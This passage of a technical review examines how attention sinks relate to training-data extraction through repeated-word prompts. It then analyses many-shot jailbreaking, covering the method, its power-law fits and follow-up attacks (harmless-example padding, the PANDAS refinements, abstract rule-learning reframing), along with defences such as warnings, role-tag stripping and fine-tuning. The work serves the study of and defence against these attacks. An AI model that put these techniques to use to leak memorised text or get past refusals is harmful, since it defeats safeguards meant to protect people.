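Yona and colleagues call these changes negligible. That is fair for Llama 2, but Mistral's scores fell on all five tests, by 0.7 points on average, so the patch may slightly impair that model. Llama 3 is missing from the comparison. The tests also use fairly short inputs, and a patch that overwrites a neuron at every position could affect performance more in long documents.

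The evidence that the patch prevents divergence is weaker than the evidence that it does little damage. The researchers show sample outputs from before and after patching, but give no success rate over a set of prompts. They also acknowledge that the patch doesn't remove the underlying weakness. Repeated tokens no longer become sinks, but the prefix still loses influence as the run gets longer. Unlike OpenAI's filter, the patch acts on the computation, so it should in principle also stop cluster inputs. There is little sign that anyone else has adopted or retested it.

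### Later tests of the mechanism

Later work has tested the explanation more than the patch. In *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks*, Kiya, Ohashi and colleagues (2026) took ordinary text without a beginning-of-sequence token and forced the 16th token to attend only to itself. If unmixed attention output identifies a first token, this should create a sink at the 16th token. The share of heads with a sink there rose from under 1% to 84% in Llama 2 7B, and from roughly zero to 74% in Llama 3.2 3B, 51% in Qwen2 7B and 47% in Pythia 1B. In Mistral 7B it rose only from 4% to 15%, but without its beginning-of-sequence token this model barely forms a sink at position 1 either.

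Applying the intervention to just the first three layers produced at least 90% of the full effect, which is consistent with Yona and colleagues' finding that the process happens early. However, in Llama 2, forcing self-attention in the first layer alone did almost nothing, even though that layer is supposed to do the marking. The second attention layer may mix in other tokens again before the sink neurons act, in which case both layers have to produce unmixed output.

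Kiya and colleagues also fed the models 64 copies of one token without changing the attention weights. In Llama 3.2 3B, every position developed the enormous entries typical of a first token. When they replaced one of the first three tokens with a different one, the entries appeared up to the replacement and subsided after it. If all tokens had equal attention scores, the different token would get less than 2% of the attention at the end of the run. It still prevented sinks, which suggests that it scores considerably higher than the repeated tokens. This is consistent with Yona and colleagues needing hundreds of repeats. The effect was weaker and less consistent in Mistral 7B and very small in Pythia 1B.

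Some newer models may not share the weakness, because their attention heads can put unneeded attention somewhere other than the first token. *Attention Needs to Focus* (Fu, Song and colleagues, 2026) compared five models and found that Llama 2 and Bloom lost their first-token sink on repeated input, while GPT-2 and OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss kept it. In gpt-oss, each head has a learned term in the softmax denominator that can absorb unneeded attention. Such designs don't always eliminate the ordinary sink. DeepSeek-V4 has a similar term, but its first token can still receive substantial attention, according to *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026). None of these comparisons tested whether the models diverge when asked to repeat a word.

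### From a broken run to memorised text

Yona and colleagues say they don't know how sinks lead to leaked training data. Their main example of a leak comes from Pythia 12B, which wrote a few sentences about 3D printing after 50 repeats of "as". They describe the output as a rephrasing of a web page in the training set. A rephrasing would not meet the exact-match standard of Nasr and colleagues, and many pages explain 3D printing in similar words. The connection to sinks is also doubtful. Fifty repeats is far fewer than any model in the table needed, and Kiya and colleagues found the weakest response to repetition in Pythia 1B.

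LLaMA 7B is a clearer reason to separate the two steps. It forms sinks after 450 repeats, and Nasr and colleagues reported that it diverges without emitting training data.

Ko and colleagues approached the second step by asking what distinguishes the few divergent outputs that contain memorised text. In their repetition runs on Llama 2 70B, they tracked the entropy of each next-token prediction,

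$$H=-\sum_{u}p_u\log_2 p_u ,$$

where $p_u$ is the probability of token $u$. Entropy is close to zero when the model is nearly certain of the next token, and high when many tokens are about equally likely. In one run, entropy rose sharply and stayed high for several tokens before the model recited Psalm 23. Runs that kept repeating the word, or that turned into nonsense, showed only lower or briefer rises. The researchers concluded that sustained high uncertainty is necessary for a leak, though not sufficient.

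The evidence from repetition doesn't support so strong a conclusion. In the researchers' main evaluation, only one in 500 repetition prompts made this model produce a memorised passage, and the averages they report come from other attacks. When the prompt was a string of random tokens, entropy averaged 6.64 bits over the five tokens before a memorised passage, compared with 6.10 bits over the first five tokens of outputs with no memorised text. These figures are equivalent to choosing among about 100 and about 69 equally likely tokens. The gap was much larger, at 7.21 bits against 3.81, for chat models that the researchers had fine-tuned and then prompted with snippets of Wikipedia. The comparison is imperfect because entropy may differ between the start of an output and the tokens before a memorised passage for reasons unrelated to memorisation.

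A better test is to raise the uncertainty deliberately and see whether more training data comes out. Ko and colleagues did this in their own attack, using a search that repeatedly swaps tokens in a prompt and keeps the swaps that increase the model's average entropy. On Llama 2 70B, the optimised prompts had an extraction rate of 22.2%, compared with 10.8% for random tokens. The rates were 16.0% and 7.4% on LLaMA-1 65B, and 6.0% and 1.2% on OLMo 7B, a smaller open model. Uncertainty, or something else that the search raises along with it, seems to make base models leak more.

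The two accounts could describe the same process. If the model processes the end of a long run like the start of a new document, many continuations are plausible and entropy should be high. A base model in that position sometimes recites a memorised document. Neither group measured sinks and entropy together, so the connection remains a guess.

It also leaves out chat training, which mattered most in the original attack on ChatGPT. On the chat version of Llama 2 70B, the optimised prompts and random tokens each extracted verbatim text in 1.2% of attempts. The rates rose to 3.0% for the optimised prompts and 2.4% for random tokens only after the researchers fine-tuned the model on questions paired with wrong answers. In that model, weakening the chat training released more memorised text than raising uncertainty did.

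## Jailbreaks built from many examples

Chat training holds back harmful answers as well as memorised text. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to answer a request it would normally refuse. *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil, Durmus and colleagues, 2024), by researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere, showed that a long list of examples can be enough. The researchers filled a model's context with invented exchanges, called shots, in which an assistant answers harmful questions, and put the real question at the end. Others had already tried this with a handful of shots. During 2023, the longest context windows grew from about 4,000 tokens to 10 million, which made room for hundreds of shots.

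The team got the exchanges from a model that follows instructions but was not trained to refuse. They shuffled the exchanges, formatted them as a chat transcript and sent it as a single message. The basic attack requires API access, because consumer products such as ChatGPT do not let users insert an invented history.

### What the first tests found

Anil and colleagues ran three kinds of test. The first used requests from four categories of misuse, the second used yes-or-no questions that reveal traits such as psychopathy, and the third used harmless questions preceded by examples of an assistant insulting the user. The table gives the percentage of harmful answers to the misuse requests from Claude 2.0, Anthropic's model at the time. A classifier that matched human labels about 98% of the time scored the answers.

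| Examples | Violence and hate | Deception | Discrimination | Illegal or regulated goods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 8 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 32 | 4 | 18 | 8 | 12 |
| 64 | 14 | 37 | 33 | 31 |
| 128 | 29 | 51 | 64 | 40 |
| 205 | 39 | 73 | 68 | 57 |

According to the paper's summary, the attack does not work at all with 5 examples and works consistently with 256. The results for misuse requests fit the claim about 5 examples well, but "consistently" is too strong for them, since attacks with 205 examples still failed on more than a quarter of requests in every category. The word suits the other two tests better. Claude 2.0 insulted users more than half the time after about 8 examples and more than 90% of the time after 256. On the psychopathy questions, Claude 2.0, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B all gave the harmful answer almost every time after around 128 examples.

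The personality questions are also the easiest case for copying, because the answer is "yes" or "no" and both words are already in the examples. An attention head could copy the right one if something else in the model determines which one fits. For a misuse request, the examples don't contain a ready-made answer to copy.

A separate group within the team repeated the attack with its own code on HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests. With 128 examples, Claude 2.0 complied with 31% of 200 requests. The best of the other attacks HarmBench's creators had tried on this model succeeded 2% of the time. Combining the examples with wording from other jailbreaks raised the compliance rate to about 40%.

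An attacker may not have examples on the topic they want to ask about, so Anil and colleagues also tested examples on other topics. When the final request was about deception, the attack failed if all the examples were about discrimination, but examples from every category except deception worked about as well as matching ones. In most other categories, mismatched examples reduced success, though it still rose with the number of examples. The model seems to pick up a general pattern of answering whatever is asked from varied examples, but only a pattern specific to one topic from narrow ones.

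Larger models were easier to attack. Within the Claude 2.0 family, they needed fewer examples to reach a given probability of a harmful answer.

### A law for the number of examples

Success rates are uninformative when they are close to zero, so Anil and colleagues also measured the negative log-likelihood (NLL) of harmful answers. They wrote a harmful answer in advance and calculated how improbable the model found it after $n$ examples. Averaged over many questions, the result followed a power law:

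$$\text{NLL}(n)=C\,n^{-\alpha}+K .$$

$C$ sets how improbable the answer is at the start, $\alpha$ sets how quickly examples change that, and $K$ is a floor that no number of examples can get below. If $K$ is zero, the number of examples needed to bring the NLL down to a threshold $\tau$ is

$$n=\left(\frac{C}{\tau}\right)^{1/\alpha}.$$

If the threshold is 1, which corresponds to a probability of about 37%, then with $C=4$, $\alpha=0.5$ and a floor of $K=0$, the attacker needs $4^2=16$ examples. Doubling $C$ to 8 raises this to $8^2=64$, while keeping $C$ at 4 and halving $\alpha$ to 0.25 raises it to $4^4=256$. With the original $C$ and $\alpha$, raising $K$ to 0.5 increases the number to 64, and if $K$ is 1 or more, the attack never reaches the threshold.

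The three constants matter for defence because a change that only raises $C$ means the attack needs more examples, but doesn't stop it. Anil and colleagues found that safety training mostly raised $C$. Replacing the labels that mark each speaker also changed $C$ but barely affected $\alpha$.

The law predicts NLL, not the attack's success rate. The NLL is a total over all the tokens of one particular answer, and for the misuse requests it was between roughly 400 and 560. The model was extremely unlikely to write that exact text, but it could still comply in other words. NLL may also fall only because the model has picked up the style of the answers. In *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) found that on Llama-3.1-8B the NLL fell steadily as they added examples, while the success rate stayed close to zero for most prompt lengths.

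The formula also can't be right for very small $n$, because it gives an infinite NLL when there are no examples. In an appendix, Anil and colleagues propose a bounded version that fits better in some cases:

$$\text{NLL}(n)=C\left(1+\frac{n}{n_c}\right)^{-\alpha}+K .$$

Here $n_c$ is roughly the number of examples at which the power law sets in.

### One attention head that averages

Anil and colleagues found similar power laws when they gave the base model behind Claude 2.0 examples from six question-answering datasets unrelated to safety. They took this as some evidence that many-shot jailbreaking works through the same mechanism as other in-context learning. To show how that mechanism could produce a power law, they built a toy model with three stages.

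In the early layers, the model gathers each example's information at that example's last token. In a middle layer, one attention head attends equally to all of these tokens and adds the average of their information to the residual stream at the final question. The remaining layers use that average and the question to produce the answer.

Let $v_i$ be what the head would write if it attended only to example $i$. After $n$ examples, it writes

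$$h_n=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}v_i .$$

If the attacker draws the examples at random, the $v_i$ have some mean $\bar v$ and covariance $\Sigma$. The average $h_n$ then lies close to $\bar v$, with a random error that has covariance $\Sigma/n$. Let $f(x+h_n)$ be the probability that the attack succeeds on a question represented by $x$. Expanding $f$ around $x+\bar v$ gives a term proportional to the error and a term proportional to its square. The error averages to zero, so the first term disappears. The second term does not, because squares cannot cancel:

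$$\mathbb{E}\left[f(x+h_n)\right]=f(x+\bar v)+\frac{1}{2n}\,\text{tr}(H\Sigma)+O\!\left(n^{-3/2}\right),$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $f$. The success rate therefore approaches its limit as $1/n$, a power law with an exponent of −1. If the limit is 80% and the attack succeeds 60% of the time with 10 examples, it should succeed about 78% of the time with 100. When the limit is above zero, the NLL approaches its own floor at the same rate.

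In the toy model, whether more examples help the attack depends on the sign of $\text{tr}(H\Sigma)$. If it is negative, the noise in a short list of examples hurts the attack, so success rises with more examples. If it is positive, success falls as the noise averages out.

Attention sinks provide a second route to the same exponent, because the first token's share of the attention shrinks as examples accumulate. If the first token has $w$ times the weight of one example, its share is

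$$\frac{w}{n+w}=\left(1+\frac{n}{w}\right)^{-1}.$$

This is the bounded power law with $\alpha=1$ and $n_c=w$. If the first token's score is 5 higher than each example's, $w$ is about 148, so the first token gets 90% of the attention at 16 examples and 37% at 256. Few-shot attacks could fail on such a head because most of its attention is still on the first token.

Continuing a repeated token by induction is a special case, in which the previous-token head performs the gathering step and the induction head performs the averaging step. All the $v_i$ are identical, so there is no noise to average out, and the prediction gets stronger as the run grows only because the sink's share of attention shrinks. When the questions and answers vary, the averaging head has to carry a summary of the task, which makes it closer to the function-vector heads that Yin and Steinhardt studied than to a head that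 matches tokens.

### The toy model against the data

In the toy model, the exponent is −1 once $n$ is large, whatever the language model or task, but the measured exponents vary. Within the Claude 2.0 family, larger models had larger values of $\alpha$. In tests on an older family of models with up to 52 billion parameters, one $\alpha$ fitted every size on the TruthfulQA questions and on a set of school maths problems, but not on the psychopathy questions. Whether size affects the exponent therefore seems to depend on the task, which the toy model does not explain.

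The misuse results also look too flat for an exponent of −1. If $K$ is zero, that exponent would cut the NLL by a factor of 64 between 1 and 64 examples. A drop from 560 to 400 over that range implies an exponent of only about −0.08. A large $K$ could hide a steeper power law, but the curve would then bend visibly on log-log axes. The attention sink could also keep the curve flat if $w$ is far above 64, but the curve should then steepen with a few hundred examples.

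A power law is weak evidence for any particular mechanism, because averaging can create one. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) discusses this for a different attack, in which the attacker sends many random variations of a prompt until one works. The success rate over a whole set of prompts can follow a power law even when the rate for each prompt does not. The same could happen with examples. Suppose that the NLL for each question falls exponentially, as $e^{-\lambda n}$, and that $\lambda$ varies between questions according to a gamma distribution with shape $\alpha$ and rate $n_c$. The average over questions is then exactly

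$$\left(1+\frac{n}{n_c}\right)^{-\alpha},$$

which is the bounded power law again, this time with any exponent. Plotting questions separately would help to distinguish this explanation from the toy model. Looking inside the model for an averaging head would be a more direct test.

Anil and colleagues did neither, and left testing the mechanism to future work. Two years later, *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (2026) said that earlier studies still had not explained the mechanism, and proposed its own explanation.

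### When the examples are harmless

If many-shot jailbreaking works by teaching a pattern of harmful answers, harmless examples should not help the attack. Kim and colleagues tested this on six main models from the Llama and Qwen families, using contexts of up to 128,000 tokens. They filled the context with harmful exchanges, ordinary exchanges, essays, or scrambled Latin placeholder text. In some runs they repeated a single exchange up to 512 times. They then asked one of 50 clearly harmful questions, and GPT-4o judged the answers.

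The table shows the percentage of successful attacks on Llama-3.1-70B. Without any examples, the attack succeeded about 3% of the time.

| Content of the examples | 1 example | 8 | 128 | 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different harmful exchanges | 46.9 | 4.0 | 4.2 | 84.8 |
| Different harmless exchanges | 83.0 | 89.5 | 1.0 | 33.1 |
| Placeholder Latin as questions and answers | 4.5 | 60.5 | 0.0 | 76.0 |
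| One harmful exchange, repeated | 32.0 | 18.8 | 4.8 | 79.1 |
| One harmless exchange, repeated | 66.0 | 52.0 | 32.4 | 84.5 |

A single harmless exchange, such as a translation or a simple equation, raised the success rate from 3% to 66%. The effect was smaller on other models. On Llama-3.1-8B, repeating a harmless exchange raised the success rate from 2% to a peak of 36% at 16 repeats, but the rate was below 1% at 512 repeats. On Qwen2.5-72B, the rate never exceeded 8%.

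These prompts began with an instruction telling the model that its safety rules were off, which is itself a jailbreak attempt. The harmless exchange may have helped that instruction work rather than overcoming the refusal by itself. Kim and colleagues also tested harmful exchanges with a neutral instruction. Llama-3.1-70B almost never complied when given up to 256 examples, but complied in 78% of cases at 512. Qwen2.5-7B complied in 92% of cases at 512, and the two smaller Llama models never complied. Kim and colleagues did not report the same test for repeated harmless exchanges.

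Kim and colleagues concluded that the length of the context matters more than its content. For their best evidence, they filled a 128,000-token context with different numbers of harmful exchanges and found that the number made little difference. On Llama-3.1-70B, the attack succeeded 88% of the time with 128 long exchanges, 85% with 512 medium ones, and 80% with 2,048 short ones.

Other results from the same experiments count against that conclusion. At the same full length, the success rate on this model was 15% when the context held essays and 95% when it held continuous placeholder Latin, so content must matter. For most kinds of content, the success rate is high with a few examples, falls sharply by 128 examples and rises sharply again near the limit of the context window, a pattern that no power law with a positive $\alpha$ can produce.

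The study does undermine the idea that the examples must be harmful. A harmless exchange still shows an assistant answering a question, so the model may copy the pattern of answering without learning anything about harm. But the placeholder text, in its continuous form, contains no questions or answers, so something other than pattern completion must have weakened refusal there. Kim and colleagues say they don't know what it is.

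The repeated exchange is also a rough check on the toy model. Identical examples have no noise to average out, so a second copy should add little beyond reducing the attention sink's share. Results on Llama-3.1-70B fit this prediction from 1 to 32 copies, with success staying between 52% and 68%. The toy model does not predict the fall to 21% at 256 copies or the jump to 85% at 512.

Safety training may explain why harmless exchanges sometimes worked better than harmful ones. Harmful exchanges worked better on Llama-3.1-8B before its chat training, and harmless ones worked better afterwards. Meta had reported training the Llama 3.1 models against many-shot attacks, so the chat model may have learned to treat a list of harmful exchanges as a sign of an attack.

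### Better examples instead of more

Ma, Pan and Farahmand (2025), in *PANDAS*, tried to make each example more effective. They added praise from the invented user after an answer, included exchanges in which the assistant first refuses and then complies after being corrected, and searched for the mix of topics that worked best on each target model. On Llama-3.1-8B, 64 ordinary examples succeeded on 45% of the requests in AdvBench, another public collection. Each change alone raised success to between 47% and 53%, and all three together raised it to 74%.

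Doubling the number of examples to 128 made both versions worse, at 42% and 58%. Ma and colleagues suggest that models of this size may handle long inputs poorly, or that safety training aimed at a particular number of examples covers other numbers less well.

These rates are hard to reconcile with the results of Kim and colleagues, who had no successes with 64 harmful exchanges on the same model. But the methods differed. Ma and colleagues gave each request three attempts with fresh examples and counted it as a success if any of them worked, while Kim and colleagues always used the model's most probable output. Ma and colleagues also had uncensored models write new examples, whereas Kim and colleagues drew most of theirs from public datasets and suspected that familiar examples might be less effective. That could also explain why they saw no benefit from mixing topics.

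*Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) points out that the context in this attack holds hundreds of harmful exchanges, which a model may simply echo. A judge that looks for harmful content would then count verbatim copying as a successful answer to the new question. The study used a different scoring method, StrongREJECT, and still found that unmodified models became more harmful as the number of examples rose from 0 to 256, so echoing probably doesn't account for the whole effect.

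Ma and colleagues also looked at attention inside Llama-3.1-8B. The share of each example's attention that went to earlier examples rose along the prompt and levelled off at around the 24th. They read this as a growing focus on the established pattern. But the share would rise and level off even if every head spread its attention evenly over the preceding text, because later examples have more earlier examples to attend to. With examples of equal length, it would rise from 69% at the second example to 98% at the 24th. The extra attention to praise and corrections is more informative, but the measure averages over every head in the model, and nobody switched off a head to see whether the attack depends on it.

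### Ten examples in a different form

By 2026, plain many-shot prompts had become a standard baseline for newer attacks. In one test in *For Research Purpose Only* (2026), they never succeeded. Attackers could still use the same idea in another form. *Involuntary In-Context Learning* (2026), by Polyakov and Kuznetsov of the security firm Adversa AI, recasts the examples as an abstract rule-learning exercise, so that a harmful answer appears as the solution to the exercise rather than as a reply to a user.

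On OpenAI's GPT-5.4, six examples written as plain questions and answers produced no harmful answers in 50 attempts, while the same content in the abstract form succeeded in 58% of attempts. The attack worked only when the examples included harmful ones. The success rate was zero with three harmless examples alone and rose to 94% when the researchers added five harmful ones. The researchers used only six examples in the plain-format test, so that result does not show that GPT-5.4 would resist hundreds.

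The strongest version of the attack, which used ten examples, succeeded in 48 of 200 attempts (24%) on HarmBench. The test covered only 20 requests, each tried ten times. One request succeeded every time, and eight never did. None of the requests succeeded when asked directly.

The researchers then tried the attack on ten OpenAI models. Six never gave a harmful answer. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o did so in about 15% of attempts, and GPT-5.4 in 1.7%, far below its rate in the other tests. A month later, Adversa AI's *100 AI Models against IICL attack* (2026) put the figure for GPT-5.4 at 66.4%, using ten new variants of the prompt on five requests. Differences in wording and requests may explain part of the range from 1.7% to 66.4%, but none of the estimates reliably measures how vulnerable GPT-5.4 is in general.

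The larger survey covered 100 combinations of model and reasoning setting from 17 developers. No variant worked on 36 of them. Anthropic's Claude models, except Claude 3.7 Sonnet, resisted every attempt, while three Mistral models gave harmful answers almost every time. Attempts succeeded 9.2% of the time with step-by-step reasoning and 39.4% of the time without it. The benefit of reasoning varied by developer, and it made Tencent's model more vulnerable.

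Polyakov and Kuznetsov suggest that induction heads lock on to the pattern of the exercise and override refusal. They had no access to the models' internals, and they call this explanation speculative. Some of their results don't fit a simple version of it. An induction head matches all tokens equally readily, so changing only the names used in the exercise should make little difference, but it moved the success rate between 42% and 100%. A head that averages over examples, as in the toy model, would ignore their order, but reordering the same six examples moved the rate between 6% and 76%. In contrast, Ma and colleagues found that successful many-shot prompts still worked after shuffling.

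The plain and abstract prompts also gave the model the same harmful answers to imitate, but only the abstract one worked. The abstract form may keep the model from recognising the request as one it should refuse, in which case a fairly weak tendency to continue the pattern would be enough. Adversa AI's comparison with other attacks fits this explanation. On the models it tested, many-shot jailbreaking and four other attacks that rely on in-context patterns succeeded in 1.1% to 6.7% of attempts, while the abstract exercise succeeded in 24.3%. Of the 14 entries most vulnerable to the exercise, 11 resisted every attempt with the other five attacks.

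## Training and prompt defences against many-shot jailbreaks

Developers can defend against many-shot jailbreaking by training the model to refuse despite the examples, or by altering the prompt before the model reads it. Anil and colleagues tried both on Claude 2.0. They judged the training methods by how training changed the constants in the power law, $\text{NLL}(n)=Cn^{-\alpha}+K$.

### Delaying the attack or stopping it

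If $K$ is zero, multiplying the intercept $C$ by $r$ multiplies the number of examples an attack needs by $r^{1/\alpha}$. Lowering the exponent $\alpha$ is usually a stronger defence, because halving it squares the number needed. If $\alpha$ is zero, extra examples don't help the attacker.

A higher intercept can still help a lot if $\alpha$ is small. When $\alpha$ is 0.5, a 10% increase in $C$ means the attacker needs only 21% more examples. In the misuse tests on Claude 2.0, the NLL fell roughly as if $\alpha$ were 0.08, and at that value the same increase more than triples the number of examples needed. The longest of those attacks used nearly 70,000 tokens, so a window of 10 million tokens would hold about 140 times as many examples. On these rough figures, a 50% increase in $C$ would be enough to offset the larger window.

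Anil and colleagues accept that a higher intercept might be enough for products with a limited context. They worry that a second jailbreak, added to the same prompt, can lower $C$ again. With $\alpha$ at 0.08, a 10% reduction in $C$ would mean the attack needed only about a quarter as many examples. Developers could also shorten the context window, but this would make the model less useful for long documents.

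### Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on Claude 2.0

Anil and colleagues first measured the effect of ordinary safety training. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate good answers. In reinforcement learning, a second model scores its answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Both methods raised the intercept but did not lower the exponent.

Some of the increase could have been an artefact. Reinforcement learning can make a model more confident in its preferred answer, which raises the NLL of every other answer. The researchers checked this by dividing the logits by a range of constants, which makes the probabilities more or less extreme. The best constant lowered the intercept only slightly compared with the increase during training, so most of the increase seems to be real.

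The researchers then trained on the attack itself. Their fine-tuning prompts contained between 1 and 10 examples. The example questions, the example answers and the final question could each be harmless or harmful, but the final answer the model learned to imitate was always harmless. The test attacks had up to 30 examples. After about a billion tokens of this training, the intercept was higher, but the exponent had hardly changed. Reinforcement learning on attacks with up to 10 examples gave the same result on a smaller Claude 2.0 model, even when attacks made up half of the training prompts. The researchers saw no significant change in $K$ either.

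One comparison helps to explain this. After fine-tuning, harmless examples in the prompt no longer made harmless answers more probable, because the model already gave such answers by default. Harmful examples still made harmful answers more probable at the same rate as before, so the training had changed the model's default answers but not how it learned from its context.

### Refusals and warnings around the prompt

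In the first of two prompt defences, the researchers started the prompt with 20 harmful questions and Claude 2.0's refusals to answer them. This cut the success rate of a 205-example attack from 61% to 54%. They describe these figures in one place as results for the deception category, and in another as results for 256 questions from all four misuse categories. The second description is probably right, because 61% is closer to the average undefended rate at 205 examples (59%) than to the rate for deception (73%).

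The averaging head in their toy model may explain why refusals do so little against a long attack. If the head attends equally to every example, 20 refusals get 9% of its attention when there are 205 examples of compliance. That can't be the whole explanation, because the refusals also made only a minor difference to shorter attacks, where they would get a much larger share. A defender could add more refusals, but would have to match the length of every attack.

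Warnings worked far better. The researchers added a paragraph before the prompt to warn Claude 2.0 that the coming question might be a trick, and a one-line reminder after it. The attack's success rate fell to 2% at 205 examples and was also low for shorter attacks. They didn't report a power-law fit for this defence, so it's unclear whether the warnings changed the exponent or raised the intercept so far that 205 examples weren't enough.

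They also didn't test the two warnings separately. The reminder at the end probably matters more, because the opening warning is tens of thousands of tokens away by the time the model answers. *Constitutional adapters* (2026) tested how distance affects a warning by inserting text from old books between a protective system prompt and a jailbreak. As the inserted text got longer, the system prompt protected less, until the model did worse than with the same text and no system prompt. Interventions on the model's activations at every token position remained effective at all lengths. That test didn't use a many-shot jailbreak, so it is only indirect evidence about Claude 2.0.

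Defending a model with a fixed reminder after every prompt would take very few resources, but Anil and colleagues did not measure how often the reminder makes the model refuse harmless requests. They also did not test it against attackers who write their examples to counter it.

### Stripping role tags

Chat models mark each speaker's text with role tags, which are usually special tokens. A company that hosts a model can delete these tokens from anything a user submits, so an attacker has to mark the invented exchanges some other way. Anil and colleagues tested three substitutes in the attack that makes Claude 2.0 insult users. They swapped the two speakers' labels, translated the labels into another language, or replaced them with "Question" and "Answer". The power law's intercept changed, but its exponent stayed about the same. The substitutes seemed to make the attack more effective, possibly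 because safety training had not covered those formats.

The researchers also studied how a model handles unfamiliar labels. They calculated the average difference between the residual stream at the user's tag and at the assistant's tag across 1,000 conversations. They then replaced the tags in other conversations with pairs of unrelated words, such as two fruits. Over the first few exchanges, the vectors at these words shifted along the measured direction until each word lined up with the right speaker. This happened even when the assistant spoke first, an order the model would not normally see. Because the model can pick up a new format this quickly, it doesn't need the official tags to recognise a dialogue.

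### Fine-tuning that flattened the curve

The most encouraging results come from a much smaller model, Meta's chat model Llama 3.1 8B. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (Ackerman and Panickssery, 2025) combined fine-tuning this model with stripping role tags. Panickssery had also worked on the Claude 2.0 study.

The training set had about 4,000 examples, and training updated every layer of the model. Some examples were many-shot attacks, containing either 8 to 49 exchanges in which an assistant answers harmful questions or 8 to 65 in which it insults the user. Each attack ended with a good reply to a new question, and the model trained only on that reply. In half of the attacks, randomly chosen fake labels replaced the usual role tags, to imitate an attacker working around a host that strips the standard ones. The rest of the training set was normal conversations and number-sequence puzzles,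 included to preserve the model's ability to learn from legitimate examples.

The test attacks used up to 48 examples. Two of the four test sets came from the same sources as the training attacks, and the other two contained harmful questions from elsewhere. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4 Turbo judged the replies. The table gives the percentage of replies judged inappropriate at the maximum length, averaged over the two judges. It also gives the slope of the logarithm of the per-token NLL, where a negative slope means that extra examples help the attacker. Judging by the published numbers, the slopes are per doubling of the number of examples.

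| Test set | Untuned | Tags stripped | Fine-tuned | Slope, tags stripped | Slope, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful questions, training source | 45 | 1 | 2 | −0.022 | −0.011 |
| Harmful questions, second source | 29 | 0 | 1 | −0.003 | +0.010 |
| Harmful questions, third source (28 examples) | 21.5 | 0 | 4 | −0.007 | +0.002 |
| Insults | 96.5 | 63.5 | 1.5 | −0.013 | +0.001 |

Fine-tuning reduced inappropriate replies to between 1% and 4% and passed the exponent test on three of the four sets. On the second source, the slope was clearly positive, so each added example made a harmful answer less probable. The power law cannot produce this with a positive $\alpha$. The model may have learned to refuse when it sees a long list of harmful exchanges. On questions from the training source, the slope was still negative. Combining the two defences gave similar slopes and made harmful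 answers slightly less probable overall.

The 45% for the untuned model is surprisingly high, given that Kim and colleagues had no successes on this model with 64 harmful exchanges. Some of the questions were probably fairly mild, which may explain part of the gap. Without any examples, the untuned model gave inappropriate answers to about 6% of the questions in the first set.

A defence like this could easily make a model refuse too much or stop learning from its context, so Ackerman and Panickssery checked for both. Given 200 harmless requests that look dangerous and 200 dangerous ones, the fine-tuned model refused significantly fewer of the harmless requests and at least as many of the dangerous ones. To test in-context learning, they showed it strings of ones and zeros, each followed by a string that labelled the digits odd or even, and gave no instructions. The model worked out the rule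 as well as it had before. This is a fairly narrow check, because the training set included similar puzzles.

The fine-tuned model scored 7.73 out of 10 on a standard test of conversation, close to the untuned model's 7.85. But in direct comparisons of their answers to ordinary questions, the judges preferred the untuned model's more than half the time and the fine-tuned model's about a fifth of the time. The fine-tuned model wrote fewer lists and explained less. Ackerman and Panickssery expect that training on a larger and more varied set of normal conversations would fix this.

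### Why the two studies disagree

Ackerman and Panickssery think their fine-tuning flattened the slope because they trained on fake labels as well as standard tags. Without the fake labels, they say, the model did not generalise beyond its training set. They suggest that tag stripping worked for a different reason: an 8-billion-parameter model has trouble reading unfamiliar labels. Claude 2.0 had no such trouble, and a stronger model than Llama 3.1 8B would probably gain less from tag stripping.

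Neither changing the labels nor stripping the tags had much effect on insult attacks. Anil and colleagues found roughly the same exponent with every set of labels. Ackerman and Panickssery measured a slope of −0.013 both with and without the standard tags, and the model still gave inappropriate replies to most of the questions.

The two studies also differ in how much of the tested range their training covered. Anil and colleagues trained on up to 10 examples and tested on up to 30. Ackerman and Panickssery trained on attacks as long as any they tested, and their result shows that training can flatten the curve over the lengths it covers. The fake labels, the choice of model or some other difference in the training must matter too, because if length were the whole explanation, the curves for Claude 2.0 should have been flat up to 10 examples and fallen after that. Anil and colleagues describe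 the whole line moving up and mention no such bend.

It's also unclear which constant Ackerman and Panickssery changed. They fitted straight lines to the logarithms, which assumes that $K$ is zero. If it isn't, the slope of the curve at $n$ examples is

$$\frac{d\log \text{NLL}}{d\log n}=-\alpha\,\frac{Cn^{-\alpha}}{Cn^{-\alpha}+K},$$

so a higher floor flattens the line even when $\alpha$ stays the same. A defender would welcome either change. With a higher floor, though, the protection depends on whether the floor lies above the level at which the model starts to comply.

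### The projected failure near 256 examples

For the test set where the slope stayed negative, Ackerman and Panickssery projected that the fine-tuned model would begin to fail at about 256 examples, or 32,000 tokens. They assumed that failures begin when the per-token NLL reaches 1, where its logarithm is zero. At 48 examples the logarithm was 0.03 and falling by 0.011 with each doubling of the number of examples. At that rate it would reach zero after another 2.7 doublings, at about 320 examples. Given the published margin of error on the slope, that number could be anywhere from about 240 to 480.

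The assumed threshold is much less certain than the slope. The researchers based it partly on the untuned model, which gave inappropriate answers about 6% of the time after four examples. But it gave them about as often with no examples, so that figure does not mark the start of the attack's effect. When the researchers stripped the role tags, the untuned model's logarithm fell to −0.06, past the supposed threshold, and 99% of its answers were still appropriate. If the fine-tuned model also kept answering appropriately until −0.06, it would fail at about 14,000 examples, given the same slope.

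It could also fail much sooner. Nobody has measured the slope beyond 48 examples, and the model was trained on at most 49 examples for harmful questions. Ackerman and Panickssery expect no sudden change, because Anil and colleagues saw none in attacks with hundreds of examples. But the models in those longer tests had not been trained against attacks up to a fixed length, and such training could cause a sudden change just past that length.

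Ackerman and Panickssery stopped at 48 examples, citing a context window of 8,192 tokens for the model. Kim and colleagues ran the same model on up to 128,000 tokens, so a direct test with more examples was possible.

### What developers report

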